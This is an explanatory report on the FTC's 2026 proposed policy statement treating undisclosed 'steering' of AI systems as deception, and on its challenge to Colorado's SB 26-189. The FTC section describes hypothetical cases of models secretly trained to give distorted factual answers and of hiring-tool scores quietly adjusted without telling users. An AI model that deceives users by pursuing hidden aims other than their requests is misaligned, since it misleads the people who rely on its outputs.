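# The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy and its challenge to Colorado's SB 26-189

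## Background: deceptive practices, preemption and the order behind the FTC's statement

In May 2026 Colorado repealed SB 24-205, the AI law it had passed two years earlier (the 2024 Act), weeks before it was due to take effect on June 30. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that help to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls it a lighter framework focused on disclosure. On July 1 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on companies that "steer" their AI systems, meaning they design them to pursue aims other than those users set or reasonably expect. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that such steering may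 deceive consumers even when a company does it to comply with a state law, and gives Colorado's new law as its example. For example, a company might sell software for ranking job applicants that ranks women below equally qualified men. The company or its customers may face a discrimination claim in Colorado if it leaves the rankings alone, and the company may face a deception claim from the FTC if it adjusts them without telling customers. The FTC would let the company avoid the deception claim by telling customers plainly what the system is designed to do, and much of the dispute is about whether any conflict remains if it does so.

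### Section 5 and the test for deception

The FTC is the federal agency for competition and consumer protection. By law it has five commissioners, no more than three from one party, but in 2026 it had two, both from the same party. Its broadest power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." Unfairness and deception are separate grounds with separate tests. The privacy lawyer Kevin Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the proposed statement relies on deception alone.

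Congress never defined deception in the Act. The working definition comes from a letter, known as the Deception Statement, that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The commissioners (two of whom dissented) went through the decided cases and drew out three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
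2. The consumer it would mislead is one acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond.
3. The point is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

A bakery that labels a pastry "made with butter" but uses margarine meets all three requirements for deception. The label is false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and some customers would have bought something else had they known. But a seller is not responsible for every misunderstanding a customer could have. The same bakery can sell "Danish pastry" baked in Ohio without deception. The FTC took this example from its own 1963 decision, which conceded that "a few misguided souls" might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

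Butter is an easy case because the label makes an express claim. Claims can also be implied, and the 1983 letter gives the FTC considerable discretion in identifying them. The agency looks at the net impression left by the whole advertisement or transaction. It treats the sale of a product as an implied claim that the product is fit for its purpose. An omission can also be deceptive, but only if a claim or a reasonable expectation would mislead consumers without the missing information. The letter explicitly states that not every omission of useful information is deceptive. The FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believe, but in other cases it needs outside evidence, such as a survey.

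Disclosure can cure a misleading impression, but fine print or a pro forma disclaimer may not be enough, because reasonable people often read only the headline. Materiality is usually the easiest element for the FTC to establish, because the agency presumes that express claims are material, as well as information about a product's central characteristics, including its purpose, cost and efficacy.

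For AI systems, the hardest part of the test is showing what users expect. AI companies seldom promise explicitly that they have made no adjustment for fairness, so the FTC has to infer that promise from how they market their products and what users reasonably assume. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) singles out that premise as open to dispute.

### What a policy statement can do

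Statutes and legislative rules get their binding force from Congress, which enacts the statutes and gives agencies the power to make the rules. An agency must normally publish a draft and take comments before a legislative rule becomes final. Policy statements do not have this binding force. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes them as advice to the public about how an agency intends to use its discretion. In a decision about guidance from other agencies, the GAO, Congress's audit office, quoted the courts' usual formula that a policy statement "does not establish a 'binding norm'" and that the agency cannot rely on it as law.

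The FTC can make binding rules against deception, but slowly. Andy Jung's *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026) lists the steps under the Magnuson-Moss Act: an advance notice, a second notice, a round of comments on each, a preliminary and then a final regulatory analysis, and probably hearings on disputed facts. The FTC must also show that the deceptive conduct is prevalent. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes in *A view from DC* that the process usually takes about seven years. The resulting rule can displace state law. In the 1980s, creditors sued over the FTC's Credit Practices Rule, which banned certain debt collection tactics that some states expressly allowed. A federal appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had written it to override state law only where the two directly conflicted.

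A policy statement cannot itself displace state law. If Section 5 already displaces some state law, it did so before the FTC wrote the statement, and the statement does not extend that effect. The law firm McDermott concluded in *Colorado narrows its AI law* that the proposal would neither preempt Colorado's law nor change what companies must do to comply with it.

Many companies will still adjust their conduct in response to the policy statement, without waiting for a court. The FTC can sue under Section 5 whenever it believes it can prove deception, with or without a policy statement, and companies can learn from this one what sort of case the agency has in mind. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, objected to this kind of influence when he was a commissioner in the minority. In a 2024 dissent, he wrote that agencies go too far when they announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly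 nonbinding Policy Statement."

The Deception Statement of 1983 is itself a policy statement, and it has shaped deception cases for four decades. Much of its standing comes from the decisions it was based on. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the FTC from a technology-law think tank, doubts that the agency could do the same for AI. TechFreedom found thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI on the FTC's website, none of which appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits. With so little settled law to distill, the FTC could at most explain how it thought the old principles might apply.

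### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. It is implied when Congress doesn't, but federal law either occupies a whole field (nuclear safety is Jung's example) or conflicts with the state law.

The FTC Act has no clause that expressly preempts state consumer law, and it does not occupy the field. Every state has its own consumer protection law, often called a "little FTC Act," and the FTC regularly works with the states that enforce them. The Act therefore preempts a state law only where the two conflict. For example, if a state ordered bakers to label margarine as butter, a baker could not obey both the state and Section 5. The FTC (2026) accepts in its announcement of the proposal that it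 is relying on implied preemption, and says that a law like Colorado's is preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." That wording leaves open whether Colorado's law conflicts with Section 5 at all. Courts have more than one test for conflict, and the FTC's claim depends heavily on which one they apply.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or national origin. For example, Colorado's Attorney General recalled in *Prepared remarks* (2025) for an AI symposium that Citigroup had used non-AI tools that discriminated against Armenian American credit applicants based on their surnames. Disparate impact means that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately, whether or not anyone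 intended it.

Software can have a disparate impact even when no one intends to discriminate. The American Civil Liberties Union gives an example in its *AI Policy Statement* (2026), a comment to the FTC on the proposal. A LinkedIn recommendation algorithm promoted male candidates over female ones, regardless of qualifications, because men looked for jobs more aggressively on the site. Courts have begun to hear disparate impact claims against the makers of AI tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man rejected for more than a hundred jobs sued the company whose screening tools the employers had all used. In 2024, a federal court in California let his disparate impact claims proceed, without deciding whether Workday's tools discriminate.

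State discrimination law and the FTC's theory of deception overlap on disparate impact. A developer can avoid disparate treatment by making its tool ignore sex and any proxies for it. To reduce a disparate impact, it may also have to compare results by group and change the data, the model or the scores until the gap narrows. Supporters of laws against disparate impact think this repairs a faulty tool. Critics think the company is changing a correct answer because a state dislikes it, and a presidential order adopted their view.

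### The December 2025 order

The White House first tried to stop state AI laws through Congress. That failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a bill of its ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. A later attempt to attach the moratorium to a defense bill also failed. On December 11, 2025, President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

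Trump complains in the order that fifty states can produce fifty sets of rules, which raises costs, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He also accuses states of requiring companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and the only law he cites is Colorado's. According to the order, the 2024 Act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," its term for unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by an AI system, "may even force AI models to produce false results." The Act had not yet taken effect, so nobody could point to a false result it had caused. A few months before this order, in Executive Order 14319, Trump had used similar language to bar federal agencies from buying models that put ideology ahead of accuracy.

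In response to this complaint, Section 7 of the order directed the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how Section 5 applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models." Trump did not define "truthful outputs" or ask the FTC whether Section 5 preempts such laws; the wording presupposes that it sometimes does. Within days of the signing, the IAPP's Zweifel-Keegan noted that presidents had historically avoided ordering specific policy outcomes from the FTC.

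The order also directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a review of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones, including any that require models to alter truthful outputs.

The deadline, 90 days after the order was signed, passed on March 11, 2026, without a statement from the FTC. Seddiq (2026) reported that day, in *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline*, that dozens of states were continuing with their own AI measures. Six weeks later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the FTC's statement and the Commerce Department's review had still not been released. An FTC spokesman wrote to the outlet that the statement would come out "very soon." The FTC issued it on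 July 1.

TechFreedom had sent its letter on March 10, the day before the deadline, asking the FTC to take public comment before adopting anything. The law does not require comment on a policy statement, but TechFreedom argued that the FTC should seek it anyway, partly for reasons specific to this case. A 1999 executive order tells agencies to consult state officials early when they make policy that affects the states. Both sitting commissioners were from one party, so neither was likely to write a dissent. And courts give more weight to an agency's reading of a statute when the agency has visibly thought it through, so comments could help the FTC as well as its critics.

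Whether or not the letter had any influence, the FTC published its statement as a proposal. The two commissioners voted 2-0 to release it and gave the public until July 31 to respond. In *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), the law firm BCLP called seeking comment a "curious step", given that policy statements have little binding force. But the FTC has often sought comment on guidance before, including its merger guidelines.

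By July, after the delay, Colorado had repealed the law that Trump had singled out. Moriarty writes that some observers had assumed the repeal would let the FTC and the White House quietly drop the statement. The FTC went ahead, and wrote that Colorado's new law raised many of the same concerns as the old one.

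## What Colorado's SB 26-189 requires

### Why Colorado replaced the 2024 Act

Colorado delayed the 2024 Act, originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026, before repealing it. Industry criticized the Act, and according to Arnold & Porter, attempts to amend it stalled in the legislature's regular 2025 session and again in a special session that Governor Jared Polis called in August. Days before the special session ended, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the Act, proposed moving the start date to June 30, 2026, and the legislature did so.

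Polis then set up a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to agree on a replacement. While they negotiated, Trump singled out the Act in the December 2025 order and the AI company xAI sued to block it. The group's proposal became the basis for SB 26-189, which went from introduction to signature in less than two weeks. The bill passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 Act had passed the House by a narrower margin of 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

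### What the new law drops

The 2024 Act mainly required developers (the companies that make a tool) and deployers (the companies that use it to make decisions about people) to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) counted disparate impact as algorithmic discrimination, so a company could have breached the duty without intending to discriminate.

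The Act also set out procedures, and a company that followed them was presumed to have met the duty unless the state proved otherwise. Deployers needed a risk-management program to identify, document and mitigate risks of discrimination. They had to complete an impact assessment for each tool at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. If a deployer discovered that its tool had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees could skip the program and the assessment under certain conditions.

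None of this survives in SB 26-189. The table compares the main duties in the two laws.

| Subject | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Fields of decision | Eight | Seven (legal services removed) |
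| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None, but existing discrimination laws apply |
| Risk-management program | Required for deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial modifications | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents | Uses, training data, limitations, and how the developer tested for and reduced discrimination | Uses, training data, limitations and instructions |
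| Notice before use | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Description of the tool's role, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that found and fixed it themselves and followed a recognized risk framework | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |

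The 2024 Act came closer than the new law does to ordering companies to change a model's output, though it did not require any particular change. A deployer's program had to "mitigate" the risk of discrimination, and its impact assessment had to list the steps it had taken. An employer that found its ranking software put women below equally qualified men, and kept using it unchanged, would have struggled to show reasonable care. The attorney general can no longer bring that case under SB 26-189, which removed the duty of care.

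### Which tools and decisions the law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. It defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a prediction, ranking or score, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and Arnold & Porter warns that it could include conventional scoring tools and rules-based systems that the 2024 Act might not have covered.

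The law has many exclusions, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. A general-purpose chatbot is excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. A company that makes a component, such as a language model, does not count as a developer if someone else builds the component into a covered tool without the company's knowledge.

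ADMT becomes "covered" when a deployer uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. That phrase has two parts, and both must be true:

1. The tool's output is more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision.
2. The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by constraining the choices left to the person deciding.

Software materially influences who gets a job if the employer interviews only the twenty applicants the software ranks highest, but not if the software only transcribes the interviews. The 2024 Act required only that the output assist in the decision and be "capable of altering" the outcome. Under the new test, the output must have affected the outcome, which could be hard to establish when a manager looks at a score and says that other things mattered more. The attorney general can write rules to clarify what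 counts as material influence, including presumptions and examples.

The decision must also fall within one of seven fields:

- education
- employment
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

SB 26-189 excludes advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention from its definition of consequential decisions. It includes employees and Colorado job applicants in its definition of consumers. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the bill therefore covers workforce decisions, which Colorado's general privacy law largely excludes.

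SB 26-189 gives several industries accommodations that Holland & Knight (2026) describes as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 Act. Creditors can rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires, if those notices also contain the information Colorado requires. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms automatically comply in their insurance business, but not in hiring. Hospitals and other organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of SB 26-189 except in employment decisions. But the exemption covers only §§ 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1706, so the liability provisions in § 6-1-1707 still apply to them.

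### Documents, notices and consumer rights

The duties start with the developer, which must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, including when not to use it
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
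- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers

The developer must also tell deployers about later changes, including updates likely to materially affect the tool's outputs and changes to its "risk mitigation." A vendor that retrained its ranking software to narrow a gap between men and women would therefore normally have to tell the employers that use it. This matters for the FTC's theory, which concerns adjustments that companies make quietly. But the duty covers updates, so it might not apply to an adjustment made before the first release, and the vendor can protect trade secrets. The notice also goes to employers, not applicants.

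Before using a covered tool, a deployer must give consumers a clear and conspicuous notice, which can be a posting or a link near the place where they apply. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. Adverse outcomes include refusals, as well as prices or terms materially worse than similar people get, if the difference is likely to limit the consumer's access to the service. On request, the consumer can learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

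The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* presented the bill as a way for people to learn "what criteria went into that decision." SB 26-189 guarantees somewhat less, because it omits the 2024 Act's requirement to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The attorney general must write rules on the content of these notices by January 1, 2027, and filed a draft in August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

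After an adverse outcome, the consumer also has the right to correct personal data that is factually wrong or materially inaccurate, and to have a person reconsider the decision as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, access to the main factors behind the system's output, and the authority to override the decision. The reviewer must not simply default to that output.

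Neither right extends to the model itself. The law excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from the right to correction. If a hiring tool records two years of experience for an applicant who has twelve, the applicant can have the number corrected and ask a manager to look at the application again, and the manager may decide to offer an interview. But the applicant cannot demand a higher score, and the employer does not have to ask the vendor to change how the tool calculates scores.

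### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on documents, records, notices and consumer rights. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which sets a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years to show that they complied.

Before suing, the attorney general must send the company a notice of violation if a cure seems possible, and the company then has 60 days to fix the problem. The attorney general can skip this step if the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The cure provision expires on January 1, 2030.

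The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That would not pay for much litigation. SB 26-189 leaves existing rights and remedies in place, however, so a rejected applicant who could bring a discrimination claim before the law still can.

### Liability for discrimination under § 6-1-1707

No provision of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* orders a company to change a model's output, but a company might do so to reduce its legal risk. The FTC's objection rests on § 6-1-1707, which deals with that risk and has nine subsections.

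Subsection (1) provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" for unlawful discrimination under state law when a covered tool materially influenced the decision. This adds little for deployers, since an employer that discriminates in hiring was already liable. It may add more for developers, because the main employment provision of the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act in the *2022 Colorado Code* (2022) applies to "an employer," and a software vendor usually does not employ the people its tool ranks. A court could read subsection (1) as making vendors liable where they were not before. However, SB 26-189 twice disclaims any new private right of action, and subsection (5) refers to violations of "existing law." These provisions suggest that a claimant would still need a basis in the older statutes to sue the vendor.

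Under subsections (2) to (4), each company is liable for its relative share of the fault. Joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole award from any one defendant, applies only where existing law permits it. If an applicant wins $100,000 from an employer and its vendor, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the vendor, the vendor owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant cannot make the employer pay the vendor's share unless some other law allows it. Under subsection (3), the section does not shift any share of liability onto the claimant that existing law would not.

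Under subsection (5), a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and the tool materially influenced the decision behind the violation. For example, a vendor that sells software for planning shifts is not liable under this section if an employer uses the software's attendance scores to choose whom to promote and the promotions turn out to be discriminatory. Under subsection (6), the employer remains responsible for its own acts, including that sort of misuse.

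Vendors' contracts often include an indemnity, which is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Subsection (7) of SB 26-189 voids an indemnity for damages that result from a company's own discriminatory acts or omissions in using ADMT for consequential decisions. An employer and its hiring software vendor therefore can't agree that one will pay for discrimination that was the other's fault.

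As an exception, a developer can enforce an indemnity if it had supplied the documents the law requires and the deployer used the tool in an unintended way. The protection in subsection (5) is broader because it applies whether or not the developer supplied those documents. Both companies can still buy insurance, and their other contract terms are unaffected.

The last two subsections rule out some defenses. Under subsection (8), complying with the notice and documentation duties does not excuse a violation of any other law. Under subsection (9), using an automated tool does not excuse a violation either, so an employer cannot defend a discriminatory rejection by saying that the software recommended it.

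Together, these provisions give a developer a financial reason to check whether its tool discriminates when customers use it as advertised. If it does, the developer can decide whether to adjust the model, warn customers, stop marketing the tool for hiring, or withdraw it. The strength of this incentive depends on what counts as discrimination, which SB 26-189 does not itself define.

### How far Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act reaches

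SB 26-189 relies on existing state laws, chiefly the Anti-Discrimination Act, whose categories do not match the bill's seven fields. The Colorado Civil Rights Division's *Fiscal Year 2024 Colorado Civil Rights Annual Report* sorts cases under the Act into employment, housing and public accommodation, which broadly means businesses that serve the public. The rules of the Colorado Civil Rights Commission (2020) add advertising. A claim about a loan or a public benefit would have to fit one of these categories or rest on another state law. Insurance has its own statute against unfair discrimination by algorithms and predictive models.

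The clearest authority on disparate impact is a housing case, *Boulder Meadows v. Saville* (2000), in which the Colorado Court of Appeals let a claimant with a disability show either discriminatory intent or discriminatory impact. According to the case note in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021), a claimant proves impact with evidence that a policy affects disabled people more than it affects other people. A landlord's screening software could have a discriminatory impact even if nobody designed it to reject disabled tenants.

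It is less clear whether the Act covers unintended impact in employment. The Act forbids an employer to refuse to hire a qualified person "because of" sex, race or another protected trait, which could mean that the claimant must show intent. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, also uses "because of," but the practice guide *Fair Employment Laws* lists disparate impact among the claims that Title VII allows. If Colorado's courts read the state Act in the same way, it covers unintended impact in hiring too.

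The case is stronger for disability. Another Colorado guide, *Litigation of a CADA Case*, cites a commission rule that the state Act's disability provisions should match the federal Americans with Disabilities Act where possible. The federal Act restricts hiring tests that tend to screen out disabled people, whatever the employer intended, unless the tests are job-related. So the state Act probably covers disparate impact on disabled people in employment, as it does in housing. It plausibly covers disparate impact by sex and race in employment too, but neither its wording nor the housing decision establishes this.

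If the state Act covers disparate impact by sex, the vendor whose software ranks women below equally qualified men could be liable in Colorado for that gap, and narrowing it could reduce the risk. If the Act requires intent, § 6-1-1707 gives the vendor much less reason to change its rankings. Its customers could still face federal claims under Title VII over the same gap, as they could before Colorado passed either law.

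## The FTC's proposal: when steering an AI system counts as deception

The vendor might narrow the gap in its rankings, either because of Colorado's law or for its own reasons. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns what the vendor tells its customers, and the FTC does not claim that Section 5 forbids the change itself. Its theory of deception depends on a promise that, in the FTC's view, AI companies have already made to everyone who uses their products.

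### The argument

A law firm's summary, Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, follows the reasoning page by page. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers have come to trust these systems with schoolwork, health, money and personal relationships, and they seldom check the answers.
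3. Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue the objective they give it. By default that includes accuracy, unless the company has told them otherwise.
4. A company that deliberately steers its system toward some other aim, without disclosing it, is likely to mislead them.
5. The company's motive makes no difference.

The promise in the first step is to try to be accurate. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) quotes the FTC's acknowledgment that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy." Sayyed, who ran the agency's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, supports parts of the proposal but objects to most of the rest. On the FTC's theory, a company breaks no promise if its chatbot gets a date wrong by accident, but it does if it trained the chatbot to get the date wrong.

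Steering an AI system counts as deception only if it also matters to consumers. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026), an advocacy group's objection to the proposal, quotes the FTC's reasoning that users may spend money on something that "does not behave as advertised," or get poor advice from a system whose maker designed it to give worse answers.

The FTC lists several motives a company might have for steering, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers, the developer's own policy preferences, and state law. None of them is a defense. This is settled law, and Sayyed accepts it. A bakery that sells margarine as butter has deceived its customers whether it wanted to save money or protect animals.

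The FTC's main example is a company "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions" when users ask factual questions, in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. A chatbot that inflated the number of women who sat in Congress in 1950 would presumably count. Free Press reads the passage as a threat to any system that tells users about slavery, which goes too far because an accurate account of slavery does not distort anything. But the group is right that the FTC gives no method for telling a distortion from an answer it dislikes. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line "may be difficult to draw."

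The other example is Colorado's law. According to Steptoe, the FTC describes it as requiring companies to avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts, including impacts from a customer's foreseeable use of that output. A company might then "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity,'" and keep quiet to hide the loss of accuracy.

This fits the 2024 Act, which included a duty of reasonable care, better than SB 26-189, which dropped it. Elsewhere the FTC more carefully describes companies as "pressured by state law," which is fair if Colorado's discrimination law covers unintended impact. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state AI rules, objects that the FTC never analyzes the state laws or identifies one that requires this conduct. The FTC acknowledges in a footnote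 that Colorado "materially revised" its law, but it does not link its remaining concerns to particular sections.

### What the FTC leaves out

The proposal does not cover hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce because of technical limits. It also does not cover a company's refusal to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, or limits that a company imposes for cybersecurity. The FTC would not call a chatbot deceptive for declining to write malware, even though this frustrates the user's objective. Fiction should fall outside the theory too, since a user who asks for a short story wants the system to make things up. The FTC takes no position on whether steering could be unfair as well as deceptive.

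Sayyed calls the distinction between hallucinations and design choices sensible and wants the FTC to expand it. Free Press is more critical, because a model can be systematically wrong without anyone having planned it. The group describes an algorithm for allocating medical funding that gave Black patients less than they needed because it took low past spending as a sign of good health. Under the FTC's distinction, such an error looks like a technical limitation, so a company could face a deception claim if it quietly corrects for the error but might not if it leaves it alone.

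The FTC could answer that steering means pursuing an aim other than the user's. A hospital that buys such a tool wants to know who is ill, so a correction that makes the tool better at identifying ill patients serves the hospital's aim and should not count as steering. The same reasoning would protect the hiring vendor if its adjustment helped employers find the best candidates. However, the FTC does not say this explicitly, and in its Colorado example it assumes that reducing a disparate impact lowers accuracy.

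### What a company would have to disclose

The proposal does not prohibit steering, and BCLP reads it as requiring disclosure. A company can change what consumers expect by telling them, clearly and conspicuously, that its system produces "outputs that prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect."

PPC Land, a trade publication, reports in *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not satisfy the FTC, and that a notice that appears once and then disappears into fine print probably would not either. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be. Sayyed considers this part of the proposal faithful to the 1983 Deception Statement.

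The FTC gives little guidance on wording. Steptoe suggests that a company could state, persistently and prominently, that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy consumers expect. For the hiring vendor, a line beside every ranking saying "We adjust these scores to reduce differences between men and women" might be enough, but a contract clause about "balancing a range of objectives" would not be.

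The disclosure requirement is awkward for a company that disagrees with the FTC's view of its conduct. According to an FTC summary, the disclosure must make clear that the company is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect." A vendor may sincerely believe that its adjustment gives employers exactly what they requested, but to be safe, it would have to describe the adjustment as a departure from their wishes. Sayyed thinks a factual description in the company's own words should be enough, and that the FTC would face a First Amendment problem if it insisted on its own characterization.

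### The marketing lines and the news story

To support its claim that companies have promised their best output, the FTC quotes marketing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket." It also quotes Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion."

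Some of these claims are more useful to the FTC than others. Nobody could prove that a chatbot is not a "thinking partner." The 1983 letter calls such language puffery, exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally doesn't pursue it. "Accurate" is closer to a factual claim, but it describes results, and the FTC concedes that companies do not guarantee those. "Truth-seeking" fits the theory best because it describes the system's aim, but ICLE doubts that a court would find such a general phrase material.

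The FTC has less evidence that any company secretly steers its system. According to Sayyed, its main support is one Fox News article from April 2026, which characterized remarks by an Anthropic employee about historical injustices. Sayyed argues that the FTC, which requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, should hold its own factual claims to a comparable standard. The FTC could have gathered better evidence under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer detailed questions. In 2025 it used that power on seven chatbot companies to study child safety.

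### The 90 percent figure

As its main evidence about consumers, the FTC writes that one AI developer found that they accept outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time." The footnote cites a Forbes column, not the developer. The column, by Ted Ladd, is dated March 5, 2026, and headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI. Let's Fix That."

The original source is almost certainly Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which came out ten days before the column. To measure how skillfully people use its chatbot, Anthropic took 9,830 conversations from Claude.ai over seven days in January 2026, keeping only substantive ones with several exchanges. A Claude model then marked each conversation for the presence or absence of eleven behaviors, such as giving examples, specifying a format or questioning the chatbot's reasoning. According to the news site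 ThePrint, one of the eleven was that the user "checks facts and claims that matter." The 91% in the headline presumably means that the model found no such check in about nine conversations out of ten.

That finding is much weaker than the FTC's sentence suggests. The researchers counted conversations rather than people, so a user who checked the facts in one important conversation but not in nine trivial ones would add nine to the unchecked total. They also could see only what users typed, so someone who looked up an answer elsewhere, ran the code, or already knew the subject would count as not checking. Anthropic lists this among the study's limitations.

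Users who do not visibly check an output have not necessarily accepted it, either. In 85.7% of the same conversations, users built on or refined earlier responses, which is not fact-checking but does not look like passive acceptance.

Anthropic also warns that its sample probably leans toward early adopters and may not represent the wider public. Experienced users may check more than most people do, or they may be more trusting. The researchers left out conversations with a single question and answer, so their figure does not cover quick lookups, in which people might check even less.

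F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a security company's survey of 1,500 users in the US and Britain, found that 35.5% rarely or never check responses that sound confident. About 90% felt that checking was their job, not the chatbot's. People may overstate how careful they are, and F-Secure has an interest in the results because it sells products to worried users. But the gap between 35.5% and the FTC's 91% is large enough that the FTC should not treat its figure as a general fact about consumers.

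Even if the figure were right, it would show only that people rely on AI outputs, as Sayyed argues, and not what they believe about how companies train the systems. A person can rely on a chatbot while assuming its maker also trained it to be polite, cautious and legally safe.

### Whether the companies made the promise

Hardly anyone disputes that hidden steering can sometimes deceive. Sayyed agrees that it can, and ICLE accepts that the FTC can pursue false claims about what an AI product does. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the think tank FDD, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. The dispute is over whether the FTC can presume the elements of deception for a whole industry.

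The FTC can infer an implied claim from an advertisement alone only if the meaning is reasonably clear. Otherwise, Sayyed writes, it needs outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as a copy test, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask them what it conveyed. The FTC has used such evidence before, and in *ECM BioFilms v. FTC* (2017), a federal appeals court accepted consumer surveys as valid evidence of an implied claim. For AI, the FTC has combined slogans from three companies into a single promise and attributed it to the industry, with no survey of how consumers understand any of the slogans.

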